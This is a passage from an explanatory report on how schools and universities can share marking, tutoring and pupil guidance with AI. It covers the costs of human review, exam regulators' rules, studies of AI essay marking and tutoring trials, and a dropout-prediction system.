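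| What the teacher does | Minutes per essay | Errors caught | Errors left | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs without looking | 0 | 0% | 100 | 250 |
| Skims the essay | 2 | 20% | 80 | 217 |
| Reads it quickly | 5 | 50% | 50 | 167 |
| Marks it again | 15 | 90% | 10 | 0 |

Most of the savings disappear if the teacher does what people imagine "reviewing" a mark involves. The table also overstates the benefit of her review, because it leaves out any correct marks she wrongly changes. If she skims and wrongly changes 2% of the 900 correct marks, she adds 18 errors, which brings the total to 98. She would have spent 33 hours to reduce the number of errors by two.

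When marking software is accurate enough, checking its marks can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the software marks 1,000 essays and gets 2% wrong, which is 20 errors. A teacher who reads the essays quickly corrects 10 of these but wrongly changes 2% of the correct marks, adding about 20 errors. The reviewed marks then contain about 30 errors, compared with 20 if she had left them alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern where the AI performed better than the person.

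The table's figures for the share of errors caught are guesses, and different guesses would give different totals. But a university that relies on human review should be able to replace them with its own figures. It can't tell whether the review does any good without knowing what share of errors its teachers catch.

### Rules that make a bad system look acceptable

Lawmakers and regulators often require a person to check an AI's output. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do the checking the policies require. Second, the policies therefore give undeserved legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms, because governments can use them while appearing to have dealt with the objections. The policies also shift responsibility from the officials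 and companies who chose and built the system to the staff who check it.

Green's argument also applies to Daniel's employer. If people object that its screening tool is unfair to fixed-term workers, the company can point out that a recruiter makes every final decision. That is true, but it doesn't fix the tool. Without the recruiter, the company would have to defend the tool itself, and might be unable to.

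A weak check is sometimes better than none, as in the Greek experiment, where teachers removed part of the error even when they trusted the AI too much. But an institution can also choose not to use the system, so an improvement over unchecked AI isn't enough to justify using it. Green proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. Other people should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. Before buying marking software, a school could do a modest version of this by asking a few teachers to check a batch of marks that contains known errors.

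### Does the checker get the blame?

If a check fails, people may blame the checker. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator of a complex automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the operator can take the moral and legal blame for a failure, and so protect the technology and the company behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a misleading control panel contributed to the operators' mistakes but the operators took much of the blame.

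*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants recruited online. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation found the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants or filing documents wrongly, but the scenario didn't say which partner had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two partners on a scale from 0 to 100.

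The employee's share was 7 to 14 points higher when the partner was an AI. This held for both serious and minor errors, and even when participants imagined being the employee. In the first experiment, they gave themselves an average of 41 points when working with a colleague and 48 when working with an AI. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose how to act, which accounted for a little under half of the effect in the one experiment that tested this explanation.

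The results support only part of Elish's account. Elish argues that operators get blamed instead of managers and developers, but participants could divide responsibility only between the employee and the partner, not assign any to the bank's managers or the AI's developer. Someone who thinks that an AI cannot deserve blame, as most philosophers do, might have assigned more responsibility to the employee only because there was no other option. Nyilasy and colleagues think that participants had no good reason to depart from an even split, but that assumes an AI can deserve blame as much as a colleague can. The experiments also did not vary how much chance the employee had to prevent the error, and blaming someone who had time, information and authority is very different from blaming someone who had none. The researchers did not preregister their plans, and all four scenarios were about bank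 loans.

Even so, the effect should worry a teacher or recruiter whose job is to approve an AI's output. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that organisations record who could overrule the AI, what it recommended and how each decision came about. Such records would protect the recruiter who rejected Daniel, because they would show how little time and information she had.

### What control requires

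Santoni de Sio and Mecacci group their remedies for responsibility gaps under the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from an earlier paper. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) asked what it takes for people to control a machine that nobody steers from moment to moment. They wrote mainly about weapons and self-driving cars, and set two conditions for such control.

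- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The system here includes the people and rules around the machine.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its capabilities and possible effects, and knows that others may rightly hold them to account.

Suppose the student's essay deserved 68 because it contained an original argument. Tracking requires the marking process to respond to that reason by moving the mark toward 68. If the software doesn't reward originality and the teacher has only two minutes to check the mark, the process doesn't meet this requirement. The teacher's signature doesn't satisfy tracing if neither she nor the person who bought the software knows its weaknesses.

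These conditions do not require a person to approve each result. If the software marks as a fair examiner would want, and an examinations officer understands its weaknesses and can withdraw it, the university may have more control than if a tired teacher signed off ninety results. The main difficulty is deciding which reasons matter. The university may care most about consistency across a thousand students, while the student cares about credit for an unusual argument. The conditions don't determine whose reasons should prevail, so the university has to decide and defend its decision.

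Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a more practical account in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge it by whether harms become less likely or less severe. By that standard, a signature that changes nothing is not effective oversight. They distinguish three increasingly demanding things that overseers might do: take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. The experiments on combining people with AI suggest that the third is rare, so an institution should probably not promise it.

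Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight of single outputs, such as a teacher correcting one mark, from oversight of the whole system. The second kind could involve comparing the software's marks across groups of students over a term and having it retrained. They add a layer of compliance, in which an officer makes sure that the institution keeps to the law and its contracts. Only oversight of the whole system would be likely to catch the hiring bias that Wilson and colleagues simulated. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

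### Arrangements that help the checker

The surest way to keep an AI's recommendation from shaping a person's judgment is to have the person judge before seeing it. *The hybrid confirmation tree* describes a method in which a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In a reanalysis of data on problems such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked images, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote and cost 28–44% less. It works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate and don't tend to make the same mistakes. A university that already has two teachers mark each dissertation could replace the second with AI and bring in another teacher only when the AI and the first teacher disagree. The method would save nothing on coursework that only one teacher marks.

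There is less evidence that the person must judge before seeing the AI's output. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies in health care by Liu and colleagues, who found better results when clinicians considered an AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one passed the work to the other. This supports having clinicians make their own assessment, but doesn't show whether they should finish it before they see the AI's.

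Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations and confidence scores, which vendors often offer as a remedy, made no significant difference on average. Explanations may help when people can learn from the results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that explanations were associated with gains in studies that gave participants feedback on whether they had been right, and with losses in studies that didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Teachers can get such feedback from second markers, but employers can't get it for the applicants they reject.

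The time spent checking matters, but it can vary from case to case. In the earlier calculation, suppose 60 of the software's 100 errors fall among 200 essays that it marks differently when asked twice. A teacher who marks those 200 from scratch and catches 90% of the errors in them spends 50 hours and leaves 46 errors overall. That is slightly fewer errors than if the teacher read all 1,000 essays quickly, and it takes 33 fewer hours. The result depends on errors clustering in this way, which the university would have to test.

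A checker also needs authority to overrule the software, and overruling it shouldn't be harder than agreeing with it, as it would be for the referees in the Nevada plan. An employer could even out the burden by asking for a sentence of reasons in both cases and auditing agreements as often as disagreements. The teacher with ninety essays would also need a later deadline, because permission to disagree is of little use to someone who has no time to form a view.

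Finally, an institution can plant errors. Airports add images of fake weapons to the X-ray scans that security staff check, which keeps the staff alert and shows how many they miss. Similarly, a department could add fifty essays with deliberately wrong marks to a batch and remove them before it releases any results. The planted errors would have to resemble the software's real ones, including marks that are a few points too harsh, and the teachers should know that the department does this. If they correct twenty of the fifty, the department knows that its review catches roughly 40% of such errors. It could then give the teachers more time and repeat the test, or publish the figure. Students would learn more from that figure than from an assurance that a teacher approved every mark.

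## How much of marking and grading can be shared?

How much judgment a marker needs depends on the question. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, describes three kinds of mark scheme. An objective scheme has one right answer, and the marker only checks whether the student gave it. A points-based scheme lists the things that earn credit, and the marker looks for them. A levels-based scheme describes different levels of performance, and the marker chooses the level that fits best, then a mark within it.

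When the answer to a question is "oxygen", examiners do nearly all their thinking before the exam, when they write the question and decide whether to accept a misspelling or the chemical symbol. A program can apply those decisions without understanding chemistry. But a marker does much of the judging of a 40-mark history essay while reading it, which is why arguments about AI marking are mostly about essays.

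Giving the mark is also only one step in the process. An exam board trains its markers on sample scripts, monitors their marks while they work and sometimes has a second person mark a script. A university moderates marks and usually sends comments to the student. An AI system could give the first mark, give a separate second mark, look for markers whose results seem odd, or draft the comments. These jobs carry very different amounts of responsibility, since software that flags a marker who is becoming harsher, for example, doesn't decide anybody's mark.

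### Why an AI may not be the only marker

Williamson's paper is a working paper for Ofqual, which regulates school exams and other qualifications in England. In September 2023, Ofqual told the organisations awarding these qualifications that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules, according to Tes' *Exams*. It repeated this in its 2024 policy on AI. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reports that Ofqual updated the policy in July 2026 but said its approach remained the same.

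One reason AI may not be the sole marker is that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the definition, which begins with the words "A person". Ofqual's rules also require criteria that assessors understand and apply accurately and consistently. Williamson argues that no current AI system exercises academic judgment, which she takes to be thinking about somebody else's thinking. The rules also require a marker to take account of everything the student was allowed to submit, and nobody could tell without further investigation whether a language model had ignored the second half of an essay.

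The definition would exclude an AI however well it marked, whereas the worry about the second half of the essay is about accuracy, so enough testing might remove it. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for using AI marks in important exams, with the right conditions and safeguards, but she thinks the evidence doesn't yet support a general case. Cesare Aloisi, head of research at the exam board AQA, took a stricter view. In *AI and exam marking* (Aloisi, 2023), he recalls having argued that AI systems could not be good markers even when accurate. Ofqual would do well to say how far it agrees with him, because better software will weaken Williamson's case for the rule but not his.

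### Why matching the examiners isn't enough

People who promote marking software often report how closely it agrees with human markers. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, a professional body that promotes technology in assessment, cites a project with more than 91% agreement with moderated marks across tens of thousands of responses. That figure is for single responses. If a paper had twenty questions and the software agreed with the examiners on 91% of them, with errors falling at random, it would agree on all twenty for only about 15% of students. Many of the errors would cancel out or make no difference to the grade, but they could easily affect a student close to a grade boundary.

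Williamson's more basic objection is that agreement with examiners doesn't establish that a program's marks are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. If the better historians in a year group also wrote longer essays, a program that counted words would agree with the examiners fairly often. Once students found out, they would write longer essays, and the agreement would disappear. A study that tests software on old essays can't detect this, because the students who wrote them didn't know a program would mark them. Williamson cites research in which scoring systems built on an early language model gave undeservedly high marks to shuffled words and to nonsense written in complex language.

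Software that learns from human marks will tend to copy the examiners' biases, and its agreement with the examiners will look like success. Overall agreement can also hide differences between groups of students. Williamson describes a 2024 study by Johnson and Zhang, who asked GPT-4o to mark essays without showing it any marked examples. They found that the gap between its marks and people's differed between ethnic groups, and that GPT-4o predicted a writer's ethnicity better than it predicted the essay's score. They couldn't establish which features of the essays were responsible.

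Good results on one exam may also be weak evidence that the software will work on another. Automated essay scoring is well established in TOEFL, a test of English that sets similar tasks to similar candidates year after year, so the cost of checking the software is spread over many uses. Exam boards in England write new papers for each session and almost never try out the questions beforehand, so they have no marked answers on which to test the software. They could have people mark a few hundred scripts from each new paper first, but that would reduce the saving. Most scripts are also handwritten, so the software would have to read the handwriting correctly before it could mark them.

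### How well do current models mark essays?

University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports a test of three recent models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 761 psychology essays. The essays came from 125 volunteers at three universities, and academics had already marked them in the normal way between 2022 and 2025. British universities mark out of 100 and group the marks into classes. A first is 70 or more, a 2:1 is in the sixties, a 2:2 is in the fifties, a third is in the forties, and anything lower is a fail. The researchers checked how often the AI put an essay in the same class as the academics had.

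| University | Essays | How students wrote them | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | Invigilated exams | 63% |
| Nottingham | 172 | Exams and coursework | 53% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | Coursework | 35% |

The researchers summarise this as matching around half the time, which is the simple average across the three universities. Most of the essays came from Manchester Metropolitan, so the rate per essay is closer to 44%.

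The researchers think the Cambridge figure was higher because the students' marks there were closer together, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models understood those essays better. If 60% of the essays at a university deserved a 2:1, a program that gave every essay a 2:1 would be right 60% of the time without reading any of them. The models made a milder version of this mistake. On average, they marked an essay several points too low if the academics had given it 75, and several points too high if the academics had given it 50.

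A second human marker would also do this to some extent. An essay given 75 is a little more likely than most to have had a generous marker, so another academic would, on average, give it slightly less. But that academic would still give about as many very high and very low marks as the first, whereas the researchers found that the models gave middling marks to nearly everything. The models also gave higher marks for length, range of vocabulary and complicated sentences, which often have little to do with academic quality. This is the problem that Williamson warns about, and a single figure for agreement would not have revealed it.

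The researchers tested the models fairly. They tried prompts ranging from one sentence to the full marking criteria with information about the usual spread of marks, and chose the best prompt for each model using a fifth of the essays. The final results include those essays, which if anything makes the models look better. The models also gave the same or similar marks when they marked an essay again, so there seems to be less reason here to worry that a student's mark would depend on the day the software ran. Later models may do better, but the three tested, each from a different company, agreed with one another much more than with the academics, so choosing a different supplier would probably not have helped much.

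Marking short answers seems easier to share with AI. Williamson cites a 2024 study by Henkel and colleagues in which GPT-4 marked short answers to reading questions about as well as expert human markers. Casabianca and colleagues examined generative AI's scores for a writing test and found the evidence too weak to justify using them without also using a human mark or an older scoring program.

### Human markers disagree too

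It would be unfair to compare the models with a perfect examiner, because human marking varies too. Research that Ofqual published in 2018 estimated that a student's chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given was about 96% in mathematics but only about 52% in combined English language and literature. These figures are for school grades, not degree classes, so they can't be compared directly with the Cambridge results. A proper comparison would require data on how often a second academic chose the same class when marking the same psychology essays without seeing the first mark.

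Human and AI errors also differ in kind. When two examiners disagree about an essay, much of the difference is chance, since one is strict and the other generous. Williamson reports the researcher Paul Newton's argument that the public tolerates this sort of error better than bias, because people accept exams as a replacement for bribery and family connections. An AI that always marks down brilliant essays or plain prose disadvantages the same students every time, whereas random errors favour nobody in particular.

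The difference between random and consistent errors matters more over a whole degree. Suppose human marks are typically off by 5 points in either direction, at random. Over 25 essays, these errors would mostly cancel, and the student's average would typically be off by about 1 point. If software takes 4 points off every first-class essay, a student who writes 25 of them ends up with an average 4 points too low, even though the software's error on each essay is smaller than the typical human error.

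Human markers don't work alone. Williamson cites the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who points out that people make important decisions within institutions designed to correct individual failings. This is his response to the claim that people's reasoning is as opaque as a machine's. In marking, the safeguards include training, monitoring and second markers. An AI system that replaced one examiner in that process might do little damage, but one that replaced all of them would also remove that correction.

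### Five ways to divide the work

Williamson compares several ways of combining AI marks with human ones. The table gives the main attraction and the main difficulty of each.

| Arrangement | Attraction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks everything and people check a sample | Saves the most time | After one bad mark that nobody can explain, people may have to mark everything again |
| AI marks and a person reviews every mark | Somebody sees each script | No saving if people review properly, and the AI's mark may sway them |
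| A person and an AI mark separately, and a reviewer looks at large differences | The AI's mark can't influence the first marker | The reviewer has to know what kinds of mistake each makes |
| AI marks most scripts and people mark the ones that it flags | People spend their time on hard cases | Students in the same exam face slightly different standards |
| AI marks some criteria and people mark others | Each can do what it is better at | The two may reward the same thing twice |

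Williamson sees no gain in efficiency from full review, although it sounds the safest option. This fits the earlier calculation for 1,000 essays. The AI's mark may also influence the reviewers, as an incorrect mark of 5 seems to have influenced the Greek teachers. Williamson adds that people can be worse at checking work than at doing it, particularly when most of what they check is right.

Having people mark only the flagged scripts depends on the software flagging those it is likely to mark wrongly. The project with 91% agreement sent people the responses that the software had marked with low confidence. Williamson warns that a language model's reported confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy. The model can assign a high probability to a mark of 58 when the essay is worth 68.

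Separate marking is the most promising arrangement, and Ofqual particularly supports using AI to check the quality of human marking. But the Cambridge results show a weakness in this check, because the models pull marks toward the middle. Suppose an excellent essay deserves 78. If the academic gives it 78 and the AI gives it 66, the difference triggers a review, and a reviewer who doesn't know about this tendency might lower the mark. If the academic wrongly gives it 66, the AI agrees and nobody looks again. The check would therefore work badly for outstanding essays unless the university also had people read a sample of the essays on which both markers agreed.

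Someone also has to be accountable for the final mark. Williamson asks whether it would be enough for specialists to monitor the statistics, for example by looking for questions on which the software's marks have drifted, and she leaves the question open. Such monitoring is a good way to catch bias, but it doesn't show why a particular student got her mark, so an exam board would also need someone who can read her script if she asks for an explanation.

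Handing the first mark to AI would also have slower effects. Many examiners are practising teachers, who learn the standard by marking and take it back to their classrooms. If AI did most of the marking, fewer people would be able to tell when it was wrong. Standards also change as subjects change, and software trained on one year's marks would keep applying that year's standards. Williamson adds that students now have a legitimate expectation that experts who understand their work will mark it. Such expectations can change, but changing them halfway through a course would be unfair.

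### Teachers who use a chatbot to mark coursework

The exam boards' Joint Council for Qualifications lets teachers use tools such as ChatGPT to help mark their own pupils' coursework, provided that the AI is never the sole or primary marker, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, called the guidance preposterous. He objects that no evidence shows general chatbots mark fairly, that teachers haven't been trained to use them for marking, and that the guidance doesn't restrict which ones they use. He also thinks neither the coursework nor the mark can be trusted, because pupils may have used the same chatbots to do the work.

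The awarding body City & Guilds takes a similar approach to the Joint Council. Its *Using AI with confidence* tells assessors that they remain fully accountable for marks and feedback they produce with AI. It is right that assessors must answer to the pupil. But a teacher can't judge when to distrust a general chatbot that nobody has tested on the coursework in question, and schools can't easily run such tests themselves. The bodies that permit the tools are much better placed to test them, so they should share the blame if the tools mark badly.

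### What happens to academic judgment?

A university student who thinks her essay deserved a better mark usually can't appeal on that ground. *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), from the higher education policy website Wonkhe, explains why. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator reviews students' complaints about their universities, but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering them to the extent that they are about academic judgment. Courts take a similar approach, because a judge is in no position to say what class a psychology dissertation deserves.

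The adjudicator defines academic judgment as a judgment on "a matter where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". A decision doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. The rule therefore presupposes that an expert looked at the work and formed a view. A student can't challenge that view, but she can challenge the fairness of the procedure and ask whether anybody formed a view, since that is a question of fact.

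Suppose the student with the 58 complains. If her teacher read the essay and settled on 58, the complaint will probably fail, even if most other academics would have given it 68. If the teacher skimmed the essay and approved the software's number, the university has to show that the mark was still an expert's judgment. The software's log might record that the teacher had the essay open for forty seconds. The more time the AI saves, the harder it is for the university to show that an expert decided the mark.

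Wonkhe describes a case that the adjudicator published in July 2025. An MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the adjudicator found it reasonable to trust the marker's account of how they had worked rather than the result of an AI-detection tool. A university that has made AI part of its marking process can't make the same denial and would have to explain what the AI did and what the academic added.

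This is one commentator's reading of the rule, and the adjudicator might accept a fairly light review, since professors sign off on marks given by teaching assistants. But a teaching assistant has read the essay and usually knows the subject, so the mark reflects an expert's judgment even if the professor adds little. With software, there may be no expert judgment for the professor to adopt.

Students might even benefit if the protection for academic judgment became weaker. It also shields careless human markers, and a student has little chance of proving that a tired academic didn't concentrate. Wonkhe treats the rule as one that universities would be unwise to lose, but a student whose university relies on AI could gain a ground for complaint that other students lack. She might win only a new mark from a person, which could be lower. A university that wants to keep the protection should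 have its academics record their own mark before they see the AI's, which would also keep the AI's mark from influencing theirs.

### The grades of 2020

After the pandemic closed schools in England in 2020, the government cancelled that summer's A-level exams, which largely decide who goes to which university. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. An algorithm from Ofqual, the exam regulator, then worked out a set of grades for each school, based heavily on the school's earlier results, and gave them to students in order of rank. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Small classes mostly kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools, where small classes are more common. Four days after students received their results, the government gave way to protests and let them have their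 teachers' grades if these were higher.

Raconteur's *Questioning the role of AI in exam marking* notes that Ofqual's 2020 algorithm used statistical methods rather than AI, and that its purpose, producing exam results without exams, was impossible. It adds that Ofqual had used algorithms for years to limit grade inflation without public fuss. That was probably because every student in those years had sat an exam that somebody had marked. In 2020, a talented student at a school that had rarely achieved top grades could lose her university place because of earlier students' results. Her teachers could defend their estimate and ranking, and Ofqual could defend the national totals, but nobody could point to anything in her own work that justified her grade.

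This case is weaker evidence against AI marking than it may seem, because a language model at least reads the student's own essay, and an examiner can read it again. But the algorithm achieved one of its main aims, keeping national results close to those of earlier years, and this did not make the grades defensible to the people who received them. An exam board that could show only that its AI marks were right on average might have the same problem.

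### Feedback and grades that follow a person

The case for sharing marking with AI is much stronger when nothing lasting depends on the result. A student who gets a poor comment on a draft can ignore it, ask her teacher about it or try something else in the next draft. AI can also give her the comment within minutes, while it is still useful. Williamson expects AI marks to become more acceptable for this sort of work. She cites the physicist Gerd Kortemeyer, who concluded that AI can give meaningful feedback on open-ended answers but might not be ready to decide important grades.

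The Cambridge study found that the models' feedback was three to eight times as long as the academics'. When the researchers kept it to a similar length, staff and students in focus groups found it hard to tell the two apart. Some liked it less once they knew its source. Many students said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work. They may expect worse feedback, but the focus groups suggest that isn't the only reason. A student who has spent three weeks on an essay may reasonably want a person to have read it. Universities could easily meet that wish by using AI on drafts and keeping a human reader for the final version.

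Williamson mentions AcaWriter, a writing tool that tells students it doesn't understand their writing the way people do, and that they needn't worry if they think it is wrong. That message is sensible for feedback but not for a grade, because employers and admissions tutors rely on grades years later without having seen the work. The student can't attach an explanation to the grade, and by then it is usually too late to challenge it.

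Comments that accompany a final grade should be treated as part of the grade, because they are the university's reasons for it. An academic who lets AI draft them should check that they match her own reasons. Weekly marks can also become more important than anyone intended. If a teacher uses a term of AI-marked exercises to predict a pupil's grades or move him to a lower set, the pupil has received a consequential grade that no person gave him. A school that uses AI to mark practice work should therefore keep those marks out of such decisions or have a teacher review the pupil's work first.

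## How much of teaching, discipline and guidance can be shared?

Teachers do more than mark work. Suppose Leah, a fourteen-year-old, starts getting her algebra wrong. Her teacher might explain it again, work out what she has misunderstood, encourage her, or notice that something is wrong at home. The school might move her to a lower set, accuse her of letting a chatbot do her homework, or advise her on which subjects to take. Software now does part of each of these jobs.

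| Duty | What AI does now | What the school still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining and practice | Explains, sets problems and responds to each answer | Choose what pupils should learn and check that they have learned it |
| Diagnosing difficulty | Infers misunderstandings from answers and picks the next problem | Find causes that don't show up in answers |
| Motivating | Sends prompts, reminders and praise | Get pupils to do the work, and know when to ease off |
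| Noticing harm | Flags worrying words that pupils type | Act on the warning, and notice what nobody types |
| Placing pupils | Predicts who will struggle | Decide, explain the decision and reverse it if it was wrong |
| Disciplining | Scores essays for signs of AI writing | Find out what happened and hear the pupil |
| Advising | Answers questions about courses and careers | Know the pupil's circumstances and answer for the advice |

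### Explaining, with a tutor checking every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the online mathematics platform Eedi, reports a test of shared tutoring in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. The 165 pupils were aged 13 to 15. When they got a question wrong, 91 of them received a hint written in advance and the other 74 entered a text chat. The platform chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the chat messages or LearnLM, a language model that Google had adapted for teaching, drafted them. A qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced every LearnLM draft before the pupil saw it.

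| What pupils did after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | AI drafts checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any question on the topic correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both AI and human tutoring were clearly better than hints at correcting the mistake. The AI's lead over human tutors on the next topic is less certain, since it could plausibly have done anywhere from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Eedi's *AI in education 7 five things I learned* suggests a reason for the lead. The developers had told the model to ask pupils about their reasoning, whereas the human tutors tended to spot the misconception and fix it quickly. If that explains the lead, human tutors with more time might do as well.

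The tutors sent 74.4% of the model's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Of their edits, 44.3% changed the pace, often because the model kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% changed the tone, for example by greeting a pupil the tutor had helped before. The researchers report only five factual errors and no harmful content, but they seem to have looked for these among the drafts that tutors had changed, which would leave out any mistake a tutor approved.

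A teacher read every word in this trial, so it can't show that the AI would be safe alone. The trial also didn't measure how much time the AI saved tutors, although an informal test afterwards suggested that they could handle more conversations at once.

Trials without that supervision give mixed results. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors that planned and taught their own lessons produced learning gains equivalent to human tutors' on the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study. The study counted gains as equivalent if they were within a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. That margin is generous, since a gain of that size would take an average student past about 60% of the others. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned English pupils to spend four weeks revising science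 either with an AI tutor called Medly or however they liked. The Medly group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on a test of the topics they had revised. But 31% of the 929 pupils never took the final test, and more pupils dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group.

Some evidence from universities suggests that it matters who designs an AI tool. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which researchers helped lecturers build AI tools for their own courses and randomly chose which classes got them first. Among 7,200 students, scores in exams taken without AI rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Maryland in which 15 of 30 professors added an assistant that the university had developed.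 Those 15 professors' students became less engaged and got lower grades. Li and colleagues attribute their gains to the lecturers' knowledge of their students, which is plausible, but their trial did not compare lecturers' tools with centrally designed ones.

### Getting pupils to do the work

An AI tutor can't help a pupil who ignores it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, struggling pupils in randomly chosen year groups practised mathematics on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for the same website without AI. The median pupil asked Khanmigo for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.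 Khan Academy's founder called the tutor a "non-event" for most students, according to Chalkbeat, an education news site.

Having a person nearby gets children to use an AI tutor slightly more. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with 355 younger children who had scheduled time with an AI reading tutor. Between 39% and 47% of those working alone never used it, and the children who did were more often the stronger pupils. Giving small groups a human tutor, who encouraged them but did not teach reading, added one to four minutes of use a week, compared with the thirty minutes the AI tutor's maker recommends, and did not improve reading scores.

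Teachers also notice when effort is turning into distress. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) describes a Cambridge trial in which 149 students attempted unfamiliar problems with a human tutor, an AI tutor or a search engine. Afterwards, 5.8% of the human-tutored group felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of the AI group and 32% of the search engine group. The AI group said they pushed themselves harder than the human-tutored group did. The trial was a single session in one college, but its results fit the LearnLM tutors' complaint about pace. A little struggle is part of learning, so the least stressful tutor isn't always the best, but somebody has to judge when the stress has become too much.

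Software can do some of the diagnosing of what a student needs to practice. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes a trial with nearly 800 Taiwanese students who were learning to program with the same chatbot. An algorithm chose each next problem for some of them, and they did better on the final exam than those who followed a fixed sequence. A wrong choice does little harm here, because the algorithm can adjust after the student's next answer. But easier problems won't help if Leah is getting algebra wrong because she has stopped sleeping.

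### Noticing harm

English courts have long compared the care a teacher owes with that of a careful parent. Hiring others to do the work doesn't transfer this duty. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could be liable for the negligence of contractors who ran a pupil's swimming lesson. That case didn't involve software, but a school that argued its duty had passed to a software vendor would have a weak case.

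An AI tutor also gives pupils a new place to say that something is wrong. If Leah types at eleven at night that she is scared to go downstairs, she needs more than a kind reply. Under official guidance in England, staff who are worried about a child should act immediately, normally through the school's safeguarding lead. A school that provides the tutor therefore needs someone to see such messages quickly. That should include nights and holidays, or the tutor should tell pupils plainly that nobody is reading their messages then.

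Software that monitors pupils' messages may catch one that a busy teacher would never have seen. But it can't see a bruise, and a pupil who knows that the school reads her messages may stop writing them. EU law mostly bans schools from using software to infer pupils' feelings from their faces or voices. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800, and concludes that the effect of AI on pupils' emotional and social development is largely unexamined.

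### Predicting who will drop out

From 2012 to 2023 Wisconsin gave middle-school pupils a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of finishing high school on time, and used it to sort them into low, moderate and high risk. The score was based on attendance, suspensions, test results, changes of school, and the pupil's school and demographic details, such as race and family income. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* called the score a "starting point for inquiry".

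*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the state's system for predicting which pupils would graduate on time ranked them well. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70% of the high-risk group. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that nearly three quarters of the system's predictions that a pupil would not graduate on time were wrong. Both findings can be true because high-risk pupils were about three times as likely as the average pupil not to graduate on time, but most of them still did. A counsellor can reasonably use the score to decide whom to talk to first, but a teacher who assumes that a high-risk pupil won't graduate on time will usually be wrong.

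Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the label helped by comparing pupils just on either side of a cut-off, who were almost alike apart from their risk category. Being in the higher category may have raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the uncertainty ranged from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. They also showed that facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average income, would identify pupils to help just as effectively as the individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Among pupils at similar schools, individual records were only weakly related to graduation.

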